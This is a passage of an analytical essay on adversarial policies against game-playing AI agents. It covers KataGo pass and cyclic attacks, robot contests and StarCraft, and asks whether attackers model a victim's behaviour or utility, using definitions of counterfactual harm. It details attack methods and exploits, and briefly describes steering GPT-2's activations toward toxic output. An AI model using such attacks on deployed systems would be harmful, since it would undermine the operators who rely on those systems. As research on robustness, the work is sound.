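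Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this account into a formula. They compare an action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$, because "had the event not occurred" is often too vague to give a definite comparison. For a medicine, the default might be a placebo. In context $x$, if the action led to outcome $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

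$U$ is the affected person's utility, and $y^*$ is an outcome that the default action might have produced in the same case. For each such outcome, the formula multiplies its probability by how much better it would have been than what actually happened. Outcomes that would have been worse count as zero here and go into a matching formula for benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

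Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility $d$ in place of a default action. An event $x$ that leads to outcome $o$ harms an agent if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse than the default: $u(o)<d$.
2. There is an alternative event $x'$ and a better outcome $o'$ such that $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

The harm is strict if, in addition, $x'$ would not actually have led to something even worse than $o$.

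For $x$ to count as a cause here, it is enough that $o'$ would have happened if $x'$ had replaced $x$ while certain other facts stayed as they actually were. This definition handles a case that defeats the simple counterfactual account. A man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack harmed him even though he would have died anyway. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack.

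Beckers and colleagues object that, under the formula above, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm, so a doctor who follows the guidelines does no harm even if the patient has a disastrous allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' definition sometimes classes harmless actions as harmful, and that it is too hard to compute except in simple cases. One clear advantage of using a default action for games is that, if the default is an ordinary opponent, losing to that opponent is not a harm, which fits the usual view of a fair match.

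### An ordinary opponent as the baseline

We can apply the definitions to You Shall Not Pass, with the ordinary blocker as the default and the runner's utility set to 1 if it crosses the line and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary blocker wins 47% of the time and the adversary wins 86%, so switching to the adversary lowers the runner's expected utility from 0.53 to 0.14. By the theorem of Richens and colleagues, expected harm exceeds expected benefit by 0.39.

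Expected harm is the probability that the runner loses to the adversary in a contest that it would have won against the ordinary blocker. This probability is at least 0.39, and it cannot exceed 0.53 because the runner would have won only 53% of the contests against that blocker. If the two results were independent, the harm would be about 0.46 and the benefit about 0.07.

Win rates alone can't determine the exact figure. Richens and colleagues make the same point with two treatments that both leave 80% of patients alive, though only one of them kills people who would have survived without it, which happens in 10% of cases. Experimenters could get closer to the figure in a simulator by replaying each contest with the same starting positions and random draws but a different blocker.

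More of the losses may count as harm under the definition of Beckers and colleagues. Suppose the adversary won a contest in which the ordinary blocker would have tackled the runner. On the simple counterfactual account, the adversary did no harm, because the runner would have lost either way. But nobody actually tackled the runner. If we hold that fact fixed, the runner would have crossed the line without the adversary, so the adversary caused the loss. All of the adversary's wins, 86% of the contests, could then involve harm if the default utility is above zero, but none do if it is set at zero on the grounds that nobody is entitled to win a game.

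The choice of default can also change whether the adversary counts as harming the victim. Two of the sumo victims lost to the adversary less often than to the best ordinary opponent. If every result except a loss counts as equally good, the adversary benefited them on balance compared with that opponent, but harmed them compared with a motionless robot, which almost never wins at sumo.

The choice of utility matters even more for the pass attack. A natural baseline is KataGo's win rate against a copy of itself, which should be about half. The table assumes that human players would award KataGo the games in which it passed.

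| What counts as good for KataGo | Average against the adversary | Average against a copy of itself | Verdict on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning under Tromp-Taylor rules | About 0 | About 0.5 | Harm |
| Winning as human players count | About 1 | About 0.5 | Benefit |
| A high value estimate after its last move | Above 0.995 | About 0.5 | Benefit |

The moves, the baseline and the formula are the same in every row. Only the first row fits the rules of the match and KataGo's training. That is a good reason to prefer it for judging how well KataGo plays, but a weaker one for judging whether anyone is worse off.

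The definitions leave open whose utility to use. Beckers and colleagues usually use that of the agent who may have been harmed, but they don't insist on this. When a parent refuses a child ice cream, for example, one might use the parent's view of what is good for the child. Similarly, one could use an owner's view of how KataGo should play. The result would be a harm by the owner's standard, and would not imply that KataGo has interests of its own. None of these experiments gives evidence about whether it does. A low value estimate is a forecast of defeat, and showing that defeat is bad for the engine itself would require a separate argument.

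### Judging harm and causing it

Anyone judging whether the adversary harmed its victim has to supply a utility for the victim, because Richens and colleagues' formula requires $U$ and Beckers and colleagues' conditions require $u$. Whoever makes the judgment also needs a baseline and some idea of what would have happened under it.

An agent can harm a victim without having a model of the victim's utility. In the setting that Richens and colleagues describe, an agent may pursue any objective and "could be entirely unaware of the user's preferences". The outcome depends on the agent's actions and their effects on the world, and the utility is used only afterwards, to evaluate that outcome.

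The pass-adversary fits this description. Training it required KataGo's moves and the game results, scored under a particular rule. It would have learned the same moves if KataGo's owner had wanted KataGo to lose, just as the rock-paper-scissors adversary learned to play paper regardless of its victim's utility.

An agent does need a utility for the other party if harm is part of its own objective. Richens and colleagues define a harm-averse agent as one that maximises

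$$U(a,x,y)-\lambda\,h(a,x,y)$$

with $\lambda$ above zero. If $\lambda$ is below zero, the agent is harm-seeking, and will accept a lower expected utility for the user in order to bring about more expected harm. Either kind of agent has to evaluate $h$, and so needs $U$. The pass-adversary's objective has no such term, although one may still ask whether an agent without it can target a loss as well as cause one.

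## Predicting what the victim will do and representing what it wants

The pass-adversary's training objective did not include KataGo's utility, but an adversary could still store information about its opponent in its weights or compute it during a game. Information about what the victim will do is different from information about what it wants.

A victim-behavior model is any part of the adversary that predicts the victim's next action in a given situation. It is accurate if its predictions match the victim's policy $\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)$. A victim-utility model is any part of the adversary that estimates how good or bad a situation or outcome is for the victim. Its estimate is correct if it matches the victim's own standard, so if the victim came to want something else, the old estimate would be wrong even if the victim kept acting as before.

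A program can predict what a victim will do without representing what it wants, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors victim favours rock. A program that stores how often the victim plays each move, and nothing about its payoffs, can work out that paper is the best reply. Another program might store the victim's payoffs but have no record of its moves. It would correctly represent which outcomes hurt the victim, but it couldn't work out which move will cause them.

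If the victim is rational, its goals help predict its moves, and its moves are evidence of its goals. Both inferences fail in the situations an adversary exploits, because there the victim acts against its own goals.

In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) asked language models to reconstruct game-playing programs from their behavior alone, without first inferring a goal. In the game BattleSnake, GPT-5 guessed that its target filters out unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food and prefers vertical moves when two options tie. This guess is a rule for predicting moves, though it reads a little like a list of wants. It is correct as long as the target moves that way, regardless of how much the target values food. As Rahmani and colleagues point out, different programs can also produce nearly identical behavior, so a good prediction doesn't establish how the target works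 internally.

### What the robot and Go adversaries contain

The robot adversary is a policy that turns the positions of the two bodies into movements, with no separate component that predicts the runner. Its weights may still contain something that works like a prediction, because training fitted them to one runner's reactions. Gleave and colleagues didn't test for this, since they analysed only the victim's activations.

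The Go adversary has its own network and also runs KataGo's network while it plays. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, which means the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read its weights.

The adversary's network probably contains a second predictor. KataGo's design includes an output that predicts the opponent's next move. This output speeds up training but isn't used to choose moves. Wang and colleagues built the adversary on the same design and kept the extra training targets. If the adversary did learn to predict KataGo, it has a model of the victim's behavior that it doesn't use when it plays.

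### Ordinary tree search

KataGo chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. A network supplies two estimates: $\hat V$, how good a position is for the player doing the search, and $\hat\pi$, the odds of each next move. One round of the search goes as follows:

1. Start from the current position and walk down the tree, choosing a move at each turn.
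2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and evaluate it with the network.
3. Update the averages for every position along the path.

After a set number of rounds, the program usually plays the move it has explored most. During the walk, it chooses its own moves by

$$\arg\max_c\;\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\hat\pi(x)[c]\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $x$ is the current position in the walk and $c$ is a position one move later. $\bar V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions explored from $c$ onward, and $S$ is the number of those positions. The second term favours moves to which the network assigns high probability and which the search has explored little, and $\alpha$ sets the term's weight.

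On the opponent's turns, the search takes the minimum instead and subtracts the second term, so the predicted opponent tends to choose the move that is worst for the searching player. In effect, an ordinary Go engine predicts its opponent's moves by assigning the opponent the reverse of its own goal.

### Two ways of simulating the victim

Wang and colleagues replaced this rule because KataGo doesn't always play the move that is worst for the adversary. In their Adversarial MCTS, the adversary still searches for its own best moves, but it gets the victim's moves from the victim's network.

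The sampling variant, A-MCTS-S, samples each victim move from the probabilities assigned by KataGo's policy head, the output that proposes moves. The adversary averages its own network's evaluations, taken only at its own turns, together with the results of finished games. This is consistent with its training, which used only data from those turns. The calculation does not use KataGo's value head.

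Suppose the adversary can either set a trap or play a quiet move. The trap gives it a 5% chance of winning if KataGo replies correctly and a 95% chance if it doesn't, while the quiet move gives it a 40% chance. Ordinary search assumes the correct reply, so with enough exploration it values the trap at about 5% and plays the quiet move. If KataGo's policy head gives the wrong reply 80% of the time, A-MCTS-S values the trap at $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.05=0.77$ and plays it.

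A-MCTS-S models KataGo without search almost exactly, though KataGo also averages its policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board. A version called A-MCTS-S++ copies this averaging, but it did no better against the victim in tests. When KataGo does search, sampling from its policy head underestimates its strength.

The recursive variant, A-MCTS-R, fixes this by starting a new tree search with KataGo's network whenever the adversary's search reaches a victim turn, and using the move that this inner search selects. If the inner search has the same settings as the real KataGo, the simulation is exact apart from the randomness in KataGo's choices. These inner searches multiply the adversary's computation by the number of positions KataGo examines per move.

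Wang and colleagues also proposed, as a cheaper option, training a separate network to imitate the victim.

### Does the recursive variant contain the victim's utility?

The inner search of A-MCTS-R uses KataGo's value head to estimate how likely KataGo is to win, and favours moves that raise the estimate. Like KataGo's own search, it assumes that KataGo's opponent will play as KataGo would. The adversary's program therefore computes KataGo's own estimate of its chances while choosing a move. If a forecast of winning counts as a measure of utility, A-MCTS-R contains a model of the victim's utility.

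The outer search uses only the move that the inner search returns. If we replaced the inner search with a device that returned the same moves with the same probabilities but evaluated nothing, the adversary would play exactly as before. KataGo's evaluation matters only because it affects the prediction, just as children's taste for sweets might matter to a shopkeeper only because it affects sales.

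In the cyclic attack, the other attack that Wang and colleagues found, the adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. If the adversary had chosen moves to lower this estimate, it would have had almost no guidance until the trap had closed, and it might have avoided the positions that make the attack work.

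Wang and colleagues also trained both Go adversaries with A-MCTS-S and used the recursive variant only in tests, so neither attack depended on simulating KataGo's value estimate during training.

| Adversary during play | Prediction of the victim's moves | Victim's value estimate | Adversary's own value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | No explicit predictor | Absent | Not used |
| Go, A-MCTS-S | From the victim's policy head | Not used | Used in choosing each move |
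| Go, A-MCTS-R | From a simulation of the victim's search | Used inside the simulation | Used in choosing each move |

### What better prediction buys

Better prediction can make a large difference when the victim searches and the adversary has not trained against a searching victim. The clearest case is the pass-adversary, which won 15.3% of games with A-MCTS-S and 87.8% with A-MCTS-R against KataGo at 8 visits (8 positions examined per move). Giving A-MCTS-S more search did not help, so the improvement seems to come from better prediction and not just extra computation.

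The benefit had mostly disappeared by 16 visits, when even the recursive variant won only 8% of its games. Correctly predicting that KataGo will not fall for the trick doesn't give the adversary another one to try.

An earlier version of the cyclic-adversary, trained only against victims with at most 256 visits, also gained from better prediction. It won all its test games with A-MCTS-R and did less well with A-MCTS-S++.

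Wang and colleagues also looked at 50 games between the cyclic-adversary and KataGo at a million visits. The adversary lost nine, and a Go expert on the team found that it had blundered from a winning position in five of them. Starting from the last winning position in each of those five games, they varied how much of KataGo's search the adversary simulated. With no simulated search, it repeated all five blunders. It avoided two with ten simulated visits, three with 100, four with 10,000, and all five with 100,000.

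These are only five positions, chosen because the adversary had failed in them, and finding the right move does not guarantee a win. But once some amount of simulation had corrected a blunder, larger amounts corrected it too, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The partial simulations are also practical, because simulating 100 visits adds only about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, compared with the million that KataGo uses.

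The final cyclic-adversary did no better with A-MCTS-R than with A-MCTS-S against victims with up to 128 visits, the most that Wang and colleagues could practically test, because A-MCTS-S already left no room for improvement. Even against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the final adversary won 95.7% of games while predicting KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search. It had trained against opponents with up to 131,072 visits, so its network had presumably learned how KataGo responds when it searches.

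Rahmani and colleagues found a similar pattern when language models wrote programs to beat a fixed target over five rounds. Every model won more often with a reconstruction of the target's code than with only the rules, and more often still with the real code. The weaker models gained most, while the stronger ones often found good strategies by playing blind. Experience against an opponent can therefore partly replace an explicit model of it. (The real code may also have shown what the target was written to maximise, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of prediction.)

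The adversaries depend heavily on how a particular victim plays. As the pass-adversary trained against the strongest KataGo network, its win rate against an earlier network fell to about 22%. Both networks had been rewarded for winning in self-play, so they differed in behavior rather than in what their training rewarded. Later versions of KataGo that had trained on cyclic positions also withstood the original cyclic attack, and the attackers had to retrain their adversary. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained cyclic-adversary won 56% of games against a May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

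The cyclic-adversary keeps a little of its strength when its predictions are wrong. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other strong engines, while its search predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. It ranked as a novice against people on a public server, where its search made the same false assumption. Wang and colleagues suspect that an accurate model of its human opponents would not have helped much, because the attacks transfer poorly even between versions of KataGo.

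### The sign-reversal objection

The strongest case against saying that these adversaries have "no utility model" comes from the definition of a zero-sum game. An adversary's value function estimates its expected future reward from each state:

$$V_\alpha(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR_\alpha^{(t)}\,\Big|\,s\Big].$$

The victim's value function $V_\nu$ is the same expression as the adversary's, $V_\alpha$, with $R_\nu$ in place of $R_\alpha$. If $R_\nu=-R_\alpha$ at every step, then $V_\nu(s)=-V_\alpha(s)$ in every state, so an accurate estimate of the adversary's value is also an accurate estimate of the victim's, with the sign reversed. The objection is that if the victim's utility is its reward in the game, the adversary has had a model of that utility all along.

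This objection is serious because it concerns the trained adversary, so the argument that the victim's reward drops out of training doesn't answer it. Training never used that reward separately, but it may still have produced a network that tracks it. In Go the correspondence is very close because the scoring rules out ties.

In the robot contests, the reversal may be inexact. The adversary's reward was negative for a tie as well as for a loss. Suppose both robots get +1 for a win and −1 for anything else, and the discount is negligible. Their values then add up to $-2p_{\text{tie}}$, where $p_{\text{tie}}$ is the probability of a tie, so

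$$V_\nu(s)=-V_\alpha(s)-2p_{\text{tie}}(s).$$

The adversary's value alone doesn't determine the victim's value if the chance of a tie varies. This only weakly answers the objection, because it doesn't help in contests that rarely end in ties.

A better reply is that two quantities can match in every case without being the same thing. A bookmaker who gives one tennis player a 70% chance of winning also gives the other a 30% chance. The estimate contains information about the second player's prospects, but it doesn't represent winning as good for that player. Similarly, the equation $R_\nu=-R_\alpha$ describes the game, and the adversary's network need not contain it.

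If only the victim's payoff changed, the adversary's value function would still be correct about the adversary's prospects, but it would no longer be the reverse of the victim's. If it were a model of the victim's utility, it would now be mistaken about the victim. It seems more natural to say that it never represented the victim's utility.

A critic can answer that the adversary never played the changed game. In all the games it played, "the adversary will win" and "the victim will lose" described the same outcomes, so training gave no reason to prefer one label for the network's output. This weakens any confident claim that the network represents only the adversary's success, but it doesn't favour the label "bad for the victim" either. At most, the matching numbers show that the adversary has information from which someone who knows the game is zero-sum can work out the victim's expected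 reward. Philosophical accounts of aiming would have to settle whether aiming at a loss requires more than this.

PPO normally trains a value function alongside the robot adversary's policy to make the policy's updates less noisy. Once training is over, the policy alone chooses the movements, so deleting the value function would leave the fallen blocker's play unchanged. The value function did help to shape the policy, but simpler methods can learn from wins and losses without one, usually less efficiently, by adjusting the policy from the total reward alone. The policy's own layers could also contain information about who is likely to win, which only an examination of the network could show.

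This reply doesn't work for the Go adversary, because its search averages its own value estimates whenever it chooses a move. For Go, we have to rely on the distinction between matching numbers and shared content. The phrase "no utility model" is therefore too strong for Go unless we add that an estimate of the adversary's own success doesn't count as one.

### Evidence from inside the network

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) draws this distinction with Othello-GPT, a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes can recover the contents of individual squares with an error rate of about 2%. When researchers change the network's internal state,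 its predicted moves change to fit the altered board, which is stronger evidence that it uses the information.

Recent probes have found information about opponents in several game-playing networks:

- *IRumAI* (2026) probed a policy for the card game rummy, trained by reinforcement learning, for the opponent's hidden hand. The 13 cards that the probe rated most likely included 47.2% of the opponent's cards, 9.9 percentage points more than card counting achieved.
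- *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) probed an image model that draws its own next chess move. Its features predicted the opponent's reply better than a description of the board did, even when that description included the correct first move.
- *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) sets out a method for reading an opponent's mix of moves from the activations of a language model in repeated games, alongside simply asking the model.

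Knowing the opponent's cards helps in predicting its actions, but the two are different. The chess and language-model probes look more directly for a model of the victim's behavior. None of the three looks for a representation of what the opponent wants.

A probe can recover a prediction from a network's activations without showing that the network uses it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Probes could recover the opponent's future moves from its activations. Cruz then replaced the activations at particular squares with those from a slightly altered board and measured how much this lowered the odds of the correct move. Replacing activations at the squares of the player's own later moves often lowered the odds. Replacing them at the squares of the opponent's replies had no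 significant direct effect when those squares differed from the squares of the player's moves. The network may use the opponent's replies indirectly, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does.

Training conditions also affect whether a network develops such a model. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train agents with memory to cook with a partner in a simulated kitchen. The agents had no objective for modelling the partner, yet probes could recover the partner's speed at each task from the agents' memory. The probes worked best when an agent had trained with many partners and could assign them tasks, less well when it had trained with only one partner, and worst when it could not influence what its partners did.

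This game is cooperative, and the probes measured ability, not utility, but the result suggests how much an adversary might model a single frozen victim. The victim's policy is the same in every game, so training can encode the victim's weaknesses in the adversary's weights, and the adversary has less need to work out during play what kind of opponent it faces. However, an adversary strongly influences its victim, and Mon-Williams and colleagues found that influence encourages modelling.

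Neither Gleave and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report probing their adversaries for a model of the victim. Finding the victim's utility with a simple probe would not show that the adversary has such a model, because in a zero-sum game the probe could succeed by reading the adversary's own value estimate. A better test would use a game in which the victim's payoff is not the reverse of the adversary's, and victims whose different rewards lead them to behave differently. The probe would have to predict the victim's payoff better than the adversary's value estimate and its predictions of the victim's moves can when combined. The experimenters would then alter the activations that carry this information and check whether the adversary starts to bring about whatever the altered activations mark as bad for the victim.

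If the victims all behaved alike, even this test would detect nothing, because differences between their rewards would not affect the adversary's training.

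## Attacks that are given the victim's reward

In a zero-sum game, an adversary can only win if the victim loses, so it is hard to distinguish an adversary trained to win from one trained to do harm. The two come apart in a general-sum game. Suppose an adversary has three moves against a frozen victim in a strategy game, with these average payoffs:

| Adversary's move | Adversary's payoff | Victim's payoff | Difference |
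|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Raid | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Wreck | −3 | −2 | −1 |

An adversary trained on its own payoff learns to build, which gives the victim its best available result. If the training reward is the victim's payoff with the sign reversed, the adversary learns to wreck, even though this lowers its own payoff. If the reward is the adversary's payoff minus the victim's, it learns to raid. The experimenter has to supply the victim's payoffs to train with either of the last two rewards.

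The robot contests already have gaps of this kind. In the version of You Shall Not Pass that Guo and colleagues describe, a blocker that stops the runner gets 1,000 points if it is still standing and 0 if it has fallen. The runner loses 1,000 points either way.

### Subtracting the victim's reward

Guo and colleagues argue that the original robot attack relied on an implicit assumption that whatever raises the adversary's reward lowers the victim's. They replaced its objective with

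$$J(\theta)=\max_\theta\big(V^\alpha_{\pi_\theta}(s)-V^\nu_{\pi_\theta}(s)\big).$$

$V^\alpha$ and $V^\nu$ are the two players' expected total rewards from state $s$ onward, and $\pi_\theta$ is the adversary's policy with weights $\theta$. The attacker sees the victim's reward at each step but not the victim's observations, value function or network. Guo and colleagues consider this realistic because rewards in such games usually depend on facts both players know, such as who won.

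The new objective changes the results of the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, in which three victims with different goals all produced the same adversary. Against the victim that wants to win, paper now scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. The victim that wants to lose always gets the same payoff as the adversary, so the difference between their payoffs is zero for every move, and the adversary has no reason to prefer one move over another. If the objective counts the victim's payoff double, the adversary learns to play scissors, which makes this victim win more often when it wants to lose.

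Each round of training has three steps:

1. The adversary plays the frozen victim, and the algorithm records both players' rewards.
2. Two networks estimate the two value functions from the adversary's observations. The algorithm uses them to calculate how much better each move turned out than expected, for the adversary ($A^\alpha$) and for the victim ($A^\nu$).
3. The algorithm updates the adversary's policy, then the two value networks.

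The policy update maximises a surrogate, a stand-in for the true objective that the algorithm can estimate from games already played:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A^\alpha,\;\rho A^\alpha\big)-\min\big(\mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A^\nu,\;\rho A^\nu\big)\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of a move under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps its input between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, to discourage large changes in a single update. The first half of the surrogate is the usual PPO objective, and the second half applies the same expression to the victim. If a move turns out 0.2 better than expected for the adversary but 0.5 better for the victim, PPO would make the move more likely, whereas this surrogate makes it less likely.

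The surrogate comes from a proof that combines a lower bound on the adversary's value after an update with an upper bound on the victim's. Subtracting the upper bound from the lower bound gives a lower bound on the new difference between the two values. Before the update, this bound equals the current difference, so an update that raises it can't reduce the true difference. The proof covers a version with an explicit penalty for changing the policy, and the clipped version only approximates it. Still, a simpler method without the bound on the victim's value had lower win rates in all five games that Guo and colleagues tested.

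### What the extra term changed

Across six runs, the new method's average win rate was higher than the original attack's by 8.2 percentage points in Kick and Defend, 24.1 in You Shall Not Pass and 14.6 in Sumo Humans. The largest gain was 56.9 points, in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources and build armies. The new method's average win rate there peaked at 98%, compared with 31% for the original attack. Guo and colleagues point out that StarCraft also gives rewards during the game, for example for collecting resources, so an adversary can raise its own reward with little effect on the victim's.

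In Sumo Ants, the adversary learned to avoid losing by jumping to the ground before the robots touch, which ends the match in a tie. It wins or ties about 88% of the time. It probably learned this because the new objective counts a loss as −2,000 and a tie as 0. In the original game, each player receives −1,000 for a tie, the same as for a loss, so an adversary trained only on its own reward gains nothing by turning a loss into a tie. Hiding the adversary from the victim made almost no difference, which suggests that this adversary exploits a rule of the game rather than a weakness in the victim's policy.

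In a comment reproduced in the supplement to Guo and colleagues' paper, a reviewer objects that the original attack, by Gleave and colleagues, was meant to train policies that minimise the victim's reward. On this reading, the right baseline for StarCraft is an adversary trained only to lower the victim's reward.

Guo and colleagues tested an adversary with a purely harmful objective, and it almost never won or tied in StarCraft. The players start in different corners of a large map, and by the time the adversary finds the victim, the victim usually has an army. The adversary has to build up its own forces before it can do much harm, and its objective doesn't reward that. In the two sumo contests, however, the same objective worked about as well as the combined one, or better, at keeping the victim from winning.

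Results from zero-sum games can't settle the dispute. In these games, $V^\alpha-V^\nu=2V^\alpha$, so maximising the adversary's reward, minimising the victim's and maximising the difference are equivalent. Guo and colleagues accept that their method has no theoretical advantage in such games.

### Adding a prediction of the victim

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, start from the same difference between value functions and show that it reduces to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a new reward:

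$$\max_{\pi^\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r^\alpha(s_t)-r^\nu(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

At each step, the learner receives the adversary's reward minus the victim's, as a single number.

Bui and colleagues also train an imitator network to copy the victim. A second network learns to distinguish the imitator's behavior from the victim's, and the imitator improves by fooling it. The adversary receives the current state and the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action. The method therefore uses the victim's reward in the objective and a model of the victim's behavior as an input to the policy.

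The researchers could have inferred the victim's reward from its behavior, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. They chose imitation instead because the rewards in these games are obvious and imitation is often better at copying what an agent does. But one version of their imitator is also trained to lower the adversary's reward, which assumes something about the victim's goal, much as ordinary tree search does.

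The table gives win rates from Bui and colleagues' own tests, using this stronger imitator for their method.

| Contest | Gleave and colleagues' method | Guo and colleagues' method | Bui and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 22% | 36% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The imitator may not account for all of the gain in Sumo Humans, because Bui and colleagues also optimise the shared objective differently. The low numbers in Sumo Ants are again due to ties, since Bui and colleagues' adversary wins or ties 80% of the time.

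They also tested the trained adversaries with the victim hidden. In Sumo Humans, their own adversary's win rate fell only from 72% to 66%, while that of the adversary trained with Guo and colleagues' method fell from 36% to 1%. Their own adversary still received the imitator's predictions, so it was not completely blind.

In You Shall Not Pass, hiding the runner from the blocker cut an ordinary blocker's win rate from 38% to 1%, but cut the win rate of an adversary trained with the original method only from 56% to 48%. That adversary evidently doesn't need to watch the runner much, as one would expect if training had already fitted its movements to this runner.

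### Reading the victim's internal state

A white-box adversarial policy can read the victim's internal state while it plays. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, tested this in a football simulator where each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained attackers against 20 fixed victims and varied what the attackers could see:

- nothing from inside the victim;
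- the probabilities of the victim's next actions and its value estimate;
- the activations of the last layer of its network, from which the victim computes both its actions and its value estimate;
- all of this information together.

All three kinds of white-box attacker learned faster and ended up stronger than the attacker with no inside information. The two that could read activations did best, and after 5 million time steps they matched what the attacker without access achieved in 50 million. (In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman also used white-box attackers to train more robust agents, but report only modest improvements from the access.)

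Some of these policies thus receive the victim's value estimate as an input, which brings them closer to having a model of the victim's utility than any of the earlier adversaries. But Casper and colleagues included the estimate because they assume that the two players' rewards are roughly opposite, so reversing its sign should help the attacker learn its own value function. They always supplied it together with the action probabilities, which could explain the improvement by themselves. The attackers that read only activations also did well without receiving the value estimate separately.

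They also trained a policy to alter the activations of GPT-2, an early language model, so that it produced toxic text. The reward measured how toxic the text was. The people who deploy the model would consider toxic text a failure, but it doesn't necessarily score badly on GPT-2's training objective, which was to predict text.

### Harming a partner without sabotage

When the players share a reward, an adversary can minimise the victim's reward simply by refusing to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage, because it hurts the adversary too. In the paper's example, one of the adversary's moves takes a point from both players whatever the victim does. An adversary trained to harm the victim always plays that move, and the victim learns nothing from it because none of its own moves would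 have helped.

Their solution is to require that the adversary's policy be the best response to some partner, though not necessarily to this victim:

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha}U_\nu(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\pi_\alpha\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi'_\nu)\ \text{for some }\pi'_\nu.$$

$U_\nu$ is the victim's expected total reward, and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi'_\nu)$ is the set of policies that give the adversary the most reward when its partner plays $\pi'_\nu$. In the example, the constraint rules out the sabotaging move. The adversary plays a move that would work with a different partner but fails with this victim, so the victim could do better by changing its policy. In a zero-sum game the constraint has no effect, because the most harmful policy is already a best response to the victim.

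To train such an adversary, Lauffer and colleagues add a third agent, the manipulator, as the adversary's practice partner. The adversary learns to get as much reward as possible when playing with the manipulator. The manipulator is trained to lower the victim's reward, but can do so only by changing what the adversary learns. It calculates how its play would affect the adversary's next learning step, and shifts towards play that would make the adversary a worse partner for the victim. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

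In this method, one agent aims to lower the victim's reward and another, the adversary, does the harm. The adversary is rewarded for doing well with its practice partner. It even trains a small amount with the agents it will later be tested against, which gives it a slight incentive to cooperate with its victim.

In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, a victim that scored 240 points with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with the adversary. The victim had learned to rely on both cooks moving clockwise, but the adversary moved counterclockwise.

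The attack was much weaker in a coin-collecting game where the players couldn't see each other. A victim trained by self-play averaged 0.98 points in training and 0.96 against this adversary. A related attack lowered the score to 0.16 by looking for partners with whom another agent does well but the victim does badly. The unconstrained adversary reduced every victim to zero by collecting no coins, which reveals little about any one victim's weaknesses.

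### Bystanders and rewards written by a language model

An attacker may also be a third party with no stake in the victim's task, such as a car in another lane that is trained to make a self-driving car fail. This bystander has no contest of its own to win, so the designer has to base its reward on something else. If the designer uses the victim's reward with the sign reversed, the bystander's value function estimates the victim's prospects by definition, and the bystander has no separate success to estimate. The designer could instead reward an event, such as a crash, without using the victim's reward. The designer would then need to know that crashes are bad for the victim, but training the bystander would require only a way to detect them.

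In a similar method by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o writes the adversary's reward functions. If GPT-4o had been told that the victim's goal was to fall over, it might well have written a different reward, even for a victim with the same policy. The victim's goal therefore affects the attack through the choice of reward, as well as through the additional training stage that uses the victim's returns.

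### What the objective leaves open

The victim's reward can shape an adversary's training without being represented in the finished policy. Bui and colleagues reward the adversary with its own payoff minus the victim's. Suppose that in one game the adversary gains a point whenever it succeeds and the victim's payoff stays at zero, while in another the adversary gets nothing and the victim loses a point. The difference is +1 in both cases. If the games are otherwise the same, the two adversaries train on identical numbers and can end up with identical weights, so nothing inside such a network could record whether the point was the adversary's gain or the victim's loss.

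Guo and colleagues' method trains a separate value network for each player's reward. But it outputs only the policy network, so the network that estimated the victim's expected reward is not used in the attack. The policy network may still encode some of that information, but the paper's activation analyses examine the victim's network, not the adversary's.

A trained adversary also doesn't respond if only the victim's reward later changes. If raids began to benefit the victim, an adversary that had learned to raid because raids lowered the victim's score would keep raiding until someone retrained it with the new rewards.

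## Accounts of targeting that need no representation

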